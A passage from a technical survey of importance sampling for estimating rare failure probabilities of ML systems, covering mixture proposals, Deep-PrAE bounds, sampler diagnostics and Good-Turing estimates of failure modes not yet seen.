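The estimate is now close to the true value of 2.64 × 10⁻⁴, with a typical 95% interval from 2.51 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.78 × 10⁻⁴. The one-sided proposal had a smaller reported error, 2.1%, even though its estimate was 88% too low, so a tester who chose between the two by reported error would have picked the wrong one.

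Equal shares are close to the best choice here. The best split gives about one draw in eight to the upper region and lowers the error to 2.0%. Cutting the upper region's share to 1% raises the error only to 3.3%. Cutting the lower region's share to 1% raises it more, because that region holds most of the failure probability, but the error is still only about 20%. So a tester who is unsure how much each mode matters gets a far smaller error from choosing poor shares than from leaving a mode out.

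### What a complete search costs

Bai and colleagues tried the procedure on two classifiers, a forest of ten trees and a small neural network with two hidden layers. Both were trained to distinguish two kinds of particle shower in telescope images, using ten measurements per image. The researchers took an image that both classifiers got right, added random noise to its measurements, and estimated the probability of a wrong answer. The forest had 53 dominating points and the network had 217. With 50,000 draws, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. Narrow intervals are often poor evidence of accuracy, but they are better evidence here because the search had shown that no failures were left to find.

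The number of variables in each mixed-integer program grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the solving time can grow much faster. For the handwritten-digit network, which has 784 inputs, a week of computing produced only the first 100 points.

The points come out in decreasing order of probability, so a tester who stops early knows that every failure still unaccounted for is at least as far from the mean as the last point found. With many inputs, this only weakly limits the total probability of those failures. With ten inputs and a last point five standard deviations out, they could have a total probability of up to 0.5%, while a single half-space at that distance has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁷. With 784 inputs, almost every ordinary draw is more than five standard deviations from the mean, so the limit is close to 100%.

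A long list also makes the sampling less efficient. The bound on the weights is proportional to r, and each component gets fewer draws. In the telescope test, 217 components shared 50,000 draws, or about 230 each.

### Deep-PrAE

A solver can analyse a small network, but not most of the systems that people want to test. Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE for black-box systems, which the tester can run on chosen inputs but can't analyse. It aims for an upper bound on the failure probability, because a bound can be correct even if the tester's picture of the failures isn't.

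The method assumes that any input more extreme than a failure also fails. Suppose that x lists how hard the car in front brakes at each moment, and that a driverless car behind it avoids a crash when the braking levels are 3 and 5. Under the assumption, the car must also be safe at any pair of levels no higher than 3 and 5, such as 2 and 4. Each passing test therefore shows that a whole rectangle of milder inputs is safe. Inputs outside these rectangles might fail, and all the real failures must be among them.

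A tester could use the outer region as it stands, but its jagged edge has a great many dominating points. Deep-PrAE smooths it with a neural network:

1. Collect passing and failing inputs with any rare-event sampler.
2. Train a network to tell them apart.
3. Adjust the network's threshold until every input that it classes as safe lies inside a certified rectangle.
4. Search for all the dominating points of the region that the network classes as failing.
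5. Estimate the probability of that region with a mixture.

The last two steps use only the network, so they need no further runs of the real system. If the assumption holds, the result is very unlikely to underestimate the true failure probability by more than a small chosen fraction. A badly trained network makes the bound loose but still correct. Failing tests give a lower bound in a similar way, because anything more extreme than a failing test must also fail.

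Arief and colleagues tested the method on four problems. The first had two inputs and two dominating points, with a failure probability as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. An ordinary cross-entropy sampler with a single normal component found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported errors were mostly below 5%. Deep-PrAE started from that sampler's draws, but its bounds still contained the true value because it treats unexplored parts of the input space as failing, whereas the sampler in effect treats them as safe. The jagged region had 64 dominating points and gave an upper bound up to 100 times looser.

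The second problem had five inputs, and the system failed whenever they lay too far from the centre in any direction. This failure set has infinitely many dominating points. Cross-entropy samplers with 25, 50 and 75 components all gave estimates that were too low, although more components helped. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds with 49 to 153 components, depending on the size of the network. In the third problem, a ten-step random walk, its upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value. The relative error of these bounds was below 5% with 30,000 draws, compared with 15% for a million plain draws.

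The fourth was a driving simulation. A driverless car followed a human-driven one for a minute while the human changed speed at random every four seconds, which gave 15 inputs. Plain sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points in one setting where the jagged region had 5,644. Arief and colleagues calculate that Deep-PrAE could check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. But they had no independent value for the crash probability, so this experiment doesn't show that the bounds were correct.

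### When a more extreme input is safer

The guarantee fails if some safe input is more extreme than one that causes a failure. Arief and colleagues checked for this in the driving simulation by plotting crashes against pairs of the first five inputs, with the others held constant. The crash regions had the expected shape in every plot. But the plots leave out ten of the inputs and any effect that needs three or more to change together. For instance, extra braking early on might make the following car slow down sooner and avoid a later crash.

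One counterexample is a two-step random walk that fails if it ends at least 4 units from its start in either direction. Steps of 5 and −0.5 end at 4.5, which is a failure. Steps of 5 and −2 end at 3, which is safe, even though neither step is shorter. Deep-PrAE would classify the first walk as safe because the second is, so its upper bound could leave out real failures.

The assumption also rules out small ranges of failures surrounded by safe inputs. If a system fails only between 3 and 3.5, the method would certify that whole range as safe after a single passing test at 5. A search is most likely to miss isolated failures like these, so the assumption excludes part of the problem the method is meant to solve.

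A tester can look for violations of the assumption in data already collected. A single failure that is milder than some passing test case disproves it. Finding none is weak evidence for it, because few pairs of test cases can be compared. With 15 independent input variables, only about one random pair in 16,000 has one case at least as large as the other in every variable. Arief and colleagues describe the assumption as a first step, and suggest that a tester might learn a transformation of the inputs that makes it true.

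### Keeping a share of ordinary inputs

Another safeguard needs no assumption about the shape of the failure set. The tester reserves a fixed share α of the draws for the deployment distribution itself, so that

q(x) = (1 − α) q₀(x) + α p(x),

where q₀ is the rest of the mixture. This *defensive component* keeps every importance weight at or below 1/α, because q(x) is never less than α p(x). Uesato and colleagues' safeguard also used plain draws, but reported either the plain estimate or the learned one. Here all the draws contribute to a single estimate.

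Suppose the tester in the worked example has again found only the upper region, but now takes 10% of the 10,000 draws from p. No weight can exceed 10. About 1,000 of the draws are ordinary inputs, each with a 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ chance of landing in the missed region. The possible outcomes are:

| Draws in the missed region | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (88% too low) |
| One | 18% | about 1.0 × 10⁻³ (3.9 times the true value) |
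| Two or more | 2% | at least 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

The defensive component cuts the true relative error from 94,000 to 1.8 by making the worst results far less extreme. Plain sampling with the same number of draws is still more accurate, with a relative error of 0.6.

It helps much less with finding the missed region, since four runs in five still give the original underestimate. With a 10% share, it would take about 129,000 draws to have a 95% chance of reaching the region. If the missed region had a probability of one in a million, 1,000 ordinary draws would reach it only 0.1% of the time. A component centred on the missed region would find about 50 failures there in 10,000 draws, even with a 1% share.

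Adding a 10% defensive component to the complete two-part mixture raises the relative error only from 2.6% to 2.8%. The component is worth including because it limits the weights, even if it rarely finds a failure. If it does find one far from every other component, the tester can add a component there and draw a fresh sample, instead of reporting an estimate that depends on one heavily weighted test.

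Renganathan and Booth shrink the defensive share as testing goes on, setting it to 0.3/n^γ in round n, where γ is between 0 and 1. The share falls slowly enough that the number of draws from p would grow without limit if testing never ended, as their proof of eventual coverage requires. Their tests on two-dimensional problems ran for 100 rounds of five draws each. By this formula, between 8 and 150 of those 500 draws came from p, depending on γ. Even 150 draws would have only a 1.5% chance of hitting a mode with a probability of one in 10,000.

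### Mixtures learned from samples

When no solver can find the dominating points, the tester has to learn the components from test results, usually by refitting the mixture in stages with the cross-entropy method. This method can place a component only where earlier draws have landed. It also needs enough draws there to estimate the component's position and shape, so adding components can make the result worse.

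*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* includes a test problem with two inputs and four failure modes, two of which hold most of the probability. At the setting where failure was rarest, an existing sampler with two components gave an average estimate 3.7% away from the true value. With four components, one for each mode, the average was 57.8% off and the spread between runs was as large as the average. The paper suggests that unequal weights may be the cause. The sampler had only 1,000 draws in each round to fit all its components, so those on the less likely modes probably had very little useful data.

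The paper's own method, Safe-ICE, starts with 20 components and removes redundant ones. On the same problem, its average estimate was 1.5% off. It first draws every input from a heavy-tailed distribution, then reduces that distribution's share to almost nothing by the final estimate. This helps the sampler explore, but it doesn't limit the final weights as a defensive component would. If the sampler loses a mode after the early rounds, few heavy-tailed draws remain to find it again.

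In Arief and colleagues' five-input problem, adding components reduced the error. The failures surrounded the centre evenly, so there were plenty to fit each extra component to. The number of components seems to matter less than whether there is enough data to fit them.

*Low-rank mixtures.* Kruse and colleagues reduce the number of parameters fitted for each component. When each input has 202 variables, the covariance matrix of one normal component has 20,503 separate entries. They fitted eight components to 2,000 inputs in each round, or about 250 inputs per component, which is far too few to estimate that many entries. Their version lets each component vary freely in only eight directions and adds the same small amount of noise in all the others, which takes about 1,600 numbers per component.

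*Sampling in a latent space.* In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) change the space in which the mixture is fitted instead of changing its components. They train a normalizing flow on simulated outcomes. The flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between a complicated distribution and a simple one, usually a standard normal. They then fit the mixture in the simple "latent" space and transform the draws back. In the original space, a broad component covering two separate failure regions wastes many draws on the nearly impossible outcomes between them. In the latent space, the outcomes form a round cloud, which is easier to explore.

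The table compares each method with ordinary normal mixtures fitted in the original space. Every result is an average over repeated runs of the cross-entropy method.

| Test | Variables | New method | Ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank: formula with four failure regions | 40 | 2% too low | 99.7% too low |
| Low-rank: the same formula | 60 | 0.1% too high | 99.9% too low |
| Low-rank: shaken oscillator | 100 | 1% too low | 99.9% too low |
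| Low-rank: shaken oscillator | 200 | 0.4% too high | 99.9% too low |
| Low-rank: F-16 with drifting sensors | 202 | 49% too low | 99.9% too low |
| Latent space: wheeled robot | 3 | 46% too high | 92% too low |
| Latent space: racing car | 8 | 4% too low | 96% too low |
| Latent space: F-16 with varied starting state | 12 | 61% too low | 100% too low |

Both methods were much better than the ordinary mixtures, but those missed nearly all the failure probability. Plain sampling is a more useful comparison, because none of these failures was very rare. On the first four tests, the low-rank method used 30,000 runs and its estimates varied by 2% to 3%, while plain sampling with the same number of runs would have had a relative error of about 19%. On the F-16, the low-rank method used about 69,000 runs and its estimates were 49% too low on average. Plain sampling with that many runs would have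 found about 42 failures and had a relative error of about 15%.

The latent-space method does even worse by this standard. The researchers trained the flow for the F-16 on a million simulated flights, and the failure they were estimating occurs about four times in a thousand. Counting the failures in those flights would have given the failure probability to within about 1.5%. The researchers note that a trained flow can be reused when the definition of failure changes, which could justify the extra simulations, but their experiments don't test this. The 20 repeated runs on the F-16 gave nearly identical estimates, so repeating the estimate would not have exposed the error.

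The latent-space method isn't designed to discover failure modes, either. The researchers supplied example points for each mode, and the method searched for inputs inside ellipsoids drawn around them. The low-rank method used no such examples. On the F-16 it produced both stalls and ground collisions, whereas the ordinary mixtures produced only stalls. Yet the ordinary mixtures scored higher on a standard measure of coverage, the share of real failures with a generated sample nearby. Kruse and colleagues noticed the missing mode by looking at plots of the flights.

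*Proposals guided by a predictor.* Renganathan and Booth's predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty along with each prediction. Where the model has no data, it gives inputs an intermediate chance of failing, so the sampler tests inputs there. On a two-input problem with four failure regions, the first five tests missed three of the regions, but the sampler had found all four by the 45th test. The model's uncertainty probably contributed more to this than the few draws from p. Their test problems had between two and five inputs, and covering the space this way is much harder with hundreds.

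The first way of combining the tests consistently underestimated the failure probability. A second, more accurate method estimates that probability from millions of quick predictions, then corrects the estimate using the real tests that the predictor got wrong. The correction can't account for a failure region that both the predictor and the real tests have missed.

Gouda, Battisti and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment*, also use a Gaussian process. They sort the predicted failures into clusters, put one mixture component on each, and use a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. On a problem with four failure modes, this took about 40 runs of the real system and gave an error of 2.3%. The best of the earlier methods they list was more accurate, with an error of 0.9%, but took 69 runs.

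Gouda and colleagues also test a problem that they describe as having two failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes a problem with the same formula as having three failure modes. Both descriptions are reasonable, because two of the three probability peaks lie in one connected region. By the definition used here, the problem has two failure modes, but a sampler with only two components may still miss one of the peaks. A tester who uses one component per known failure mode can therefore have too few.

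### Mixtures of prompts

The inputs in all these experiments are lists of numbers, whereas a chatbot's inputs are text, and p depends on what its users type. A language model trained on past conversations can estimate the probability of a prompt, but that estimate doesn't provide a simple rate function, a half-space to exclude, or a direction in which prompts become more extreme.

A tester could adapt the step that excludes a half-space to prompts by comparing probabilities instead of using geometry. For normally distributed inputs, the half-space beyond a dominating point a contains exactly the inputs that are at least e^(I(a)) times as likely under a's component as under p. For prompts, the tester could choose a number K and treat a failing prompt as accounted for if some component generates it at least K times as often as users do. If the mixture has r components in equal shares, every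 such prompt has a weight of at most r/K. The tester would then search for failures among the remaining prompts, perhaps with an attacker trained for diversity.

Choosing the centre of each component is harder, because the most likely failing prompt is not a typical one. Suppose that users write prompts of 100 words and choose the most likely next word 60% of the time. The most likely prompt uses the most likely word every time, and its probability is about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A typical prompt uses a less likely word about 40 times. A component that produced only slight variations on the most likely prompt would miss nearly all the prompts that people write.

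The same is true of numerical inputs when there are many of them. Random noise in 784 pixels typically has a total size of about 28 standard deviations, although the most likely single value is no noise. The shifted normal distribution handles this because it moves the centre and keeps the noise. A component for prompts should likewise change the subject while keeping the ordinary variety of wording, length and spelling. Rahn and colleagues' model for writing typical questions in a given category comes close to this.

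Small mismatches between the component and real users also compound, because the weight of a prompt is a product of ratios, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 200 tokens, the variance of the weight is about 6 times its squared mean, which is manageable. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance is about 66 million times the squared mean, and the estimate is useless.

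A tester can avoid this by weighting whole categories instead of individual texts. Take the invented chatbot that fails on every question about invisibility (one question in 10,000) and every request for a phone number (one in 1,000). The tester gives each category 45% of 1,000 tests and leaves 10% for ordinary questions:

- invisibility: 450 failures × 0.0001/0.45 = 0.1
- phone numbers: 450 failures × 0.001/0.45 = 1.0
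- estimate: (0.1 + 1.0)/1,000 = 11 in 10,000

This is the correct answer, with a relative error of about 3%. In practice, the tester would need to know accurately how often each category occurs in real traffic. The test questions would also have to resemble real ones within each category. If real users ask for phone numbers in ways that the chatbot handles better or worse than the test versions, the estimate will be wrong, and the weights won't correct it.

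No solver can check every possible prompt and prove that no other failures remain, so the search ends when the tester runs out of ideas or money. After that, only the ordinary questions are likely to expose a kind of failure that nobody has listed. This example has 100 of them, so a third kind of failure that affected one question in 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing.

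## What the sampled weights can and cannot reveal

After running an importance sampler, a tester usually calculates several statistics from the weights and outcomes before trusting the estimate. These checks are good at finding problems among the sampled failures, but they can all look reassuring when the sample has missed most of the failure probability.

We can calculate the value of each check in the earlier example with two failure regions. The system fails when x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.5, and a tester who draws 10,000 inputs from N(4, 1) gets an estimate of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the true 2.64 × 10⁻⁴.

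*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for this kind of estimate to be accurate. The condition applies to a series of problems, for instance one in which failures become ever rarer. Let Y be a failing input picked at random from the failures that occur in real use. The ratio of the estimate to the true P approaches 1 if and only if w(Y)/(nP) approaches zero.

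In the example, nP is 2.64. About 88% of real failures lie in the lower region, where every weight is at least 3.6 billion, so w(Y)/(nP) is over a billion for them. For the failures in the sample, this ratio is at most 0.00013. The condition depends on the failures users would meet, but the tester has weights only for the failures the sampler produced.

### Relative error and effective sample size

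Let yᵢ = w(xᵢ)cᵢ be the contribution of test i, which is zero if the test passes. The observed relative error is s/(P̂√n), where s is the sample standard deviation of the yᵢ. A large value means a few tests contribute most of the estimate, so the tester needs more draws or a better proposal. In the example, the relative error is 2.1%, which looks excellent.

This check has a weakness because s is estimated from the same draws. According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), approximating the variance is usually harder than the original problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that a small observed variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. For any tolerance, they found a sample size at which the observed variance will probably be below that tolerance. This sample size is the same for every problem,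 however many samples the estimate needs to converge. It is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters as a point of principle. They did not prove this for scaled versions such as the relative error, but Arief and colleagues' theorem about two failure regions covers a case where the relative error also misleads.

The *effective sample size* is meant to show how many equally weighted draws the sample is worth. Its usual formula is

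ESS = (Σ yᵢ)² / Σ yᵢ²,

which lies between 1 and n. A very small value means that a few draws dominate. If R is the observed ratio of variance to squared mean, ESS is approximately n/(1 + R), so it contains the same information as the relative error. A tester who reports both has really done only one check.

In the example, the one-sided proposal has an R of 4.5 and an effective sample size of about 1,820. The complete mixture, which covers both regions and gives the right answer, has an effective sample size of only about 1,280. If the tester could put the true variance into the formula, the result for the one-sided proposal would be about one ten-billionth, but a value calculated from a sample can never be below 1.

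*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Jian Xu, 2026) reports the same problem in neural samplers, networks trained to draw from a distribution given by a formula. One sampler exactly reproduced a single component of an eight-part mixture. Its effective sample size was 98% to 99.6% of the maximum, although it missed 87% of the probability. Trained samplers that covered two of the eight components had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% of the maximum and missed 78% to 87% of the probability.

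Xu also proved a general bound. If a sampler's density is within a factor of e^δ of the correct one on the part of the target it covers, its effective sample size is at least a fraction e^(−4δ) of the draws, however much of the target it misses. For δ = 0.1, that is 67%. A high effective sample size therefore shows that the sampler fits the part it covers, but not how large that part is.

Many programs calculate the effective sample size from the weights of all the draws, including those that passed. In the example, this is typically about 10 out of 10,000, which could worry a tester, but the missed region isn't the cause. The effective sample size would still be about 10 if the system failed only at x ≥ 4, even though N(4, 1) would then be a good proposal and the estimate would be accurate to about 2%. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) repeats a related criticism, that checks based only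 on weights can miss important information about where the samples lie and about the quantity being averaged (here, whether each test failed).

The formula is rough even for its original purpose. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) re-examined its derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* and concluded that it rests on too many assumptions to be a reasonable approximation.

### The share of the largest weight

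A simpler check is the largest contribution's share of the total, max yᵢ / Σ yᵢ. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) uses a version based on all the weights and treats a large share as a sign that a few extreme samples may dominate the estimate. In the example, the largest failing weight is about 0.1% of the total. The share calculated from all the weights is typically about a quarter, again because of inputs that passed.

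Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend averaging this share over repeated samples, instead of using the variance, and comparing the average with a threshold such as 1%. In one of their tests, the proposal was a fair coin flipped 100 times and the target was a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from the first draw to the millionth, wrongly suggesting that even small samples were accurate. The average share was large for small samples, which correctly indicated that they were inaccurate.

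They expect the check to work if the logarithm of the weight is nearly the same for most of the target distribution. With the coins, the weights change gradually from one outcome to the next, so a sample that is too small still contains a few weights much larger than the rest. The two-region example has a wide gap instead, with a logarithm of −8 or less for 12% of real failures and 22 or more for the other 88%.

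Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a case where their check fails. The proposal picks one of N points with equal probability, while the target puts slightly more than half its probability on the last point. With N at a million, 99% of sets of 10,000 draws never include the last point. In those sets, all the sampled weights are equal, so the largest weight's share of the total is 0.01%, the smallest it can be, and the estimate is half the true value.

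### The tail of the weights

A sample may contain no extreme weights even though the proposal can produce them. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, try to predict such weights from the largest ones sampled. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for distribution tails, to the M largest weights. For n draws, M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, so 10,000 draws give an M of 300. The fitted shape, k̂, measures how slowly the tail decays. Weights with shape k have finite moments only up to order 1/k, so their variance is infinite if k is above one half.

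Vehtari and colleagues recommend these thresholds:

- below 0.5, the variance is finite and the estimate converges well
- from 0.5 to 0.7, convergence is slower but still useful in practice
- above 0.7, the estimate and its error bar are unreliable

In the example, k̂ is above 1 if the tester uses all the weights. The 300 largest weights belong to inputs below about 2.1, all of which passed, so a proposal that worked perfectly well for a single region would get the same high k̂. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest a version of k̂ tailored to the quantity of interest, c. If c can be zero, as it is for a passing test, they multiply each weight by √(1 + c²). This factor is 1 for a pass and 1.41 for a failure, so the passing inputs still dominate and k̂ barely changes.

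A tester could instead fit the tail to the failing inputs alone. In the example, none of their weights exceeds 0.00034, so k̂ is about −1, far inside the safe range. Even perfect knowledge of the weights would not produce a warning, because all their moments under N(4, 1) are finite, which makes the theoretical shape 0. Yet their variance is far too large for any practical sample.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, apply k̂ to approximations used in Bayesian statistics and warn that it "will not detect unseen modes". In their illustration, the true distribution has two separate peaks holding 80% and 20% of the probability, and the approximation fits only one. All the weights are then practically equal, so k is 0.

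They also argue that an approximation that misses a mode in one variable will usually fit badly enough elsewhere to produce a high k̂. In a model of cancer data with 7,129 measurements per patient, their approximation missed a mode in at least one variable, and k̂ was 9.8. A high k̂ is therefore worth investigating. But this argument depends on the approximation also fitting badly where it has samples, which need not happen if the missed mode is isolated.

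### Agreement between repeated runs

If ten testers repeated the example, each with a new set of 10,000 draws, nearly all their estimates would be within 5% of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that any of the ten reached the lower region would be about one in 300 million. Agreement between runs shows only that the method gives a repeatable answer, though disagreement would show that the runs were too short or that some had found failures that others missed. In the earlier F-16 experiment with a latent-space sampler, 20 runs gave nearly the same estimate, which was 61% too low.

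Statisticians often measure agreement with a statistic called R̂. For several runs of m draws each,

R̂ = √[(m − 1)/m + B/(mV)],

where V is the average variance within a run and B is m times the variance of the runs' averages. If the runs differ only by chance, B is close to V and R̂ is close to 1. In the example it equals 1 to three decimal places. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) studies R̂ for a related method, which draws from a fixed proposal and then accepts or rejects each draw. It concludes that R̂ has a real chance of approving an accurate simulation and an inaccurate one alike.

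Repetition is more informative if the runs start from different places. Yao and colleagues suggest using widely scattered starting points to discover a second mode. For a trained attacker, this might mean starting from different models or different sets of example attacks. Even so, if each independent run has a 1% chance of finding a mode, 32 runs will all miss it 72% of the time, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

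Jian Xu built a check on this principle. It searches for the target's peaks from R random starting points and compares the results with those of a search from a quarter as many. The check passes if the larger search finds few new peaks and few peaks that only one start reached. It passed in 16 of 60 trials, and in 15 of those the estimate of the missing probability was accurate to within 0.01. In one inaccurate case, searches with 8 and 32 starts found the same four of the eight peaks, and the estimate was wrong by 0.29.

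On a harder problem, five independent searches looked for the stable arrangements of a cluster of 13 atoms. Each used 6,000 starts and found between 413 and 446 of the roughly 1,500 that exist, so similar counts across searches don't show that the searches are nearly complete. Xu had also expected the most probable arrangements to be the easiest to find, but at higher temperatures they often were not.

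Xu's search also follows the slope of a known formula. A tester who sees only whether a system passed or failed has no slope to follow and would have to repeat the whole failure search from each starting point.

### Does low variance prove good coverage?

Uesato and colleagues used the efficiency of their estimator as evidence that it sampled from all possible failures. They reasoned that if it greatly undersampled any kind of failure, the large weights of those failures would make its variance very high.

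This is correct for the true variance. In the example, missing the lower region raises the true ratio of variance to squared mean to 8.8 × 10¹³. But the variance observed in a sample rises only if the sample contains some of the undersampled failures. Suppose the tester adds a second component, N(−3.5, 1), and gives it a varying share of the 10,000 draws:

| Share given to the second component | Expected failures in the lower region | Relative error the tester will usually see |
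|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 50 | about 20% |
| 0.2% | 10 | about 40% |
| 0.002% | 0.1 | 2.1% |
| None | practically 0 | 2.1% |

As coverage gets worse, the observed error first rises and then falls back to its lowest value. The variance is a useful warning in the second and third rows, where the sampler reaches the lower region, but too rarely. In the fourth row, nine runs in ten contain no failures from that region and give the same underestimate, with the same small observed error, as the one-sided proposal. The remaining runs usually give estimates several times too high.

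A low variance is therefore evidence only against partial undersampling. Uesato and colleagues also ran long plain tests, which are better evidence because their starting conditions came straight from p, so the learned predictor had no influence over which failures appeared. At the typical failure rates, these tests would have contained about 5,000 driving crashes and 180 humanoid falls. Two standard errors were at most 5% of the failure probability for driving and 20% for the humanoid.

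A tester with such a set of failures can also check Beh and colleagues' condition directly by calculating each failure's importance weight under the proposal. A weight that is large compared with nP indicates that the proposal undersamples failures of that kind. But the humanoid reference run was about 40 times as long as plain sampling needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, so nobody would run it in an ordinary evaluation.

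### The average weight

If the proposal covers everything that p can produce, the weights p(x)/q(x) of all the draws, passing and failing, average 1 in the long run, because Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. An average well below 1 means the sample has missed a large part of p. Unlike the other checks, this one compares the sample with a value known in advance.

In the example, the average weight is usually around a half, because N(4, 1) almost never produces the lower half of ordinary inputs. The proposal fails the check, as it should. But the calculation doesn't use the test outcomes, so the same draws would give the same average if the system failed only at x ≥ 4 and the proposal were sound. The ideal proposal has an even lower average, 0.000264, because it draws only failing inputs, in proportion to p, which makes every weight equal to P.

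A good value is no more informative about the failures. Suppose 10% of the draws come from a defensive component and the rest from N(4, 1). The average weight is then 1, give or take about 0.03. The lower failure region contributes only 0.00023 to this average, less than a hundredth of the random variation. Missing the region therefore barely changes the average, and 79% of such runs miss it completely.

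The check tests coverage of p, but an accurate estimate needs coverage of the failure set, which Xu's version tests instead. Xu proved that when a sampler misses some modes, its average weight equals the target's total multiplied by the fraction of the target it covers. In tests with samplers that missed 10.4% of the target, the average fell short by 10.4% each time, even when the sampler also visited the remaining modes in the wrong proportions.

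For failures, the equivalent average is the estimate itself, P̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ, and the total to compare it with is P. The shortfall, P − P̂, would show exactly how much the sampler had missed, but the tester can't calculate it because P is the unknown quantity being estimated.

### What an honest interval costs

The upper bound that Dietrich and colleagues calculate comes from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which combines the variance seen in the sample with an allowance for large values that the sample may not contain. If no weight can exceed W, then with probability at least 1 − β,

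P ≤ P̂ + √(2s² ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

The last part, called the range term, is the allowance for unseen failures. Take the example with a 10% defensive component, so that W is 10, and use 95% confidence. In a typical run that misses the lower region, the three parts are:

- estimate: 0.000032
- variance term: about 0.000002
- range term: 7 × 10 × 3.69/(3 × 9,999) = 0.0086

The bound is about 0.0086, or 33 times the true probability of 0.000264. It is correct, but almost all of it comes from the range term, which would be the same if every test had passed. Reducing the range term to the true probability would take about 326,000 draws. The plain 3/n bound would reach that probability after about 11,000 tests with no failures.

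W must be the largest weight that the proposal allows. If the tester with the one-sided proposal instead used the largest failing weight in the sample, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.000034, about an eighth of the true probability. The one-sided proposal's weights have no limit, so the inequality gives no bound for it.

A sharper inequality could improve the bound by at most a factor of three. Suppose an unknown failure mode has a probability of 0.003 in ordinary use, and only the defensive component reaches it. About 1,000 of the 10,000 draws are ordinary inputs, so the run has a 5% chance of missing the mode. No method can give a typical run a bound below 0.003 and still be right 95% of the time, unless it assumes that no such mode exists. Plain sampling would give the same bound with 1,000 tests and no failures. The other 9,000 draws make the estimate for the known region more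 precise, but they don't protect against modes the tester doesn't know about.

The tester can lower W by drawing more inputs from p, but this makes the method more like plain sampling. A much narrower interval requires information from outside the sample, such as a solver's proof that the system has no other failures.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error, or effective sample size of the failing draws | Too few draws, or a known mode that the sampler reaches too rarely | Any mode absent from the sample |
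| Share of the largest weight | An estimate that depends on one or two tests | A mode with huge weights that no draw has reached |
| Pareto k̂ | Signs of a heavy tail among the sampled weights | An isolated mode beyond the sampled weights |
| Agreement between runs | Random variation, and modes that only some runs find | A mode that every run misses |
| Average weight of all draws | Large parts of ordinary use that the proposal rarely reaches | A failure mode too rare to change the average |
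| Empirical Bernstein bound with capped weights | How large P could be, even with a missed mode | Whether P is far below the range term |

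## Estimating the probability of failure modes not yet seen

If a search found many kinds of failure only once each, it has probably missed others. Statisticians use this idea to estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of the kinds of event that a sample has not yet contained. With a random sample of ordinary use, this estimates how likely users are to meet a new kind of failure. If the failures come from an attacker instead, it estimates how likely the attacker is to find a new kind, which can be very different.

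### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds that don't appear in a sample. If a sample has n observations and f₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the estimate is f₁/n. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) traces it to Good and Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

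Suppose a developer collects 100 failures from ordinary use of a chatbot and sorts them into eight kinds, with counts of 48, 30, 12, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three kinds appear only once, so an estimated 3% of the failures that users meet belong to kinds the developer hasn't seen. If the 100 failures came from 100,000 conversations, the developer can also treat each conversation as an observation and all the successful ones as a single, very common kind. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is then 3 in 100,000.

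This works because each failure in the sample can be treated as if it were found after the other 99. Exactly three of the 100 are the only failure of their kind, so 3% would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next failure has about the same chance of being new.

The algebra is short. If kind c has probability p_c, the chance that it appears exactly once in n independent observations is n p_c (1 − p_c)ⁿ⁻¹. The average value of f₁/n is therefore

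Σ p_c (1 − p_c)ⁿ⁻¹.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) point out in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that this is exactly the average missing mass after n − 1 observations. The sample has n observations, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

The same reasoning applies to facts in a language model's training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues calculate in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

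### Estimates from ordinary users

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the estimate for beta tests, in which ordinary users try software before its release. Each observation is one user's encounter with a defect. The paper calls f₁/n an upper bound on the risk from unseen defects, but f₁/n is an upper bound only on average. The table shows the paper's results for the smaller samples in a simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs.

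| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 57% |
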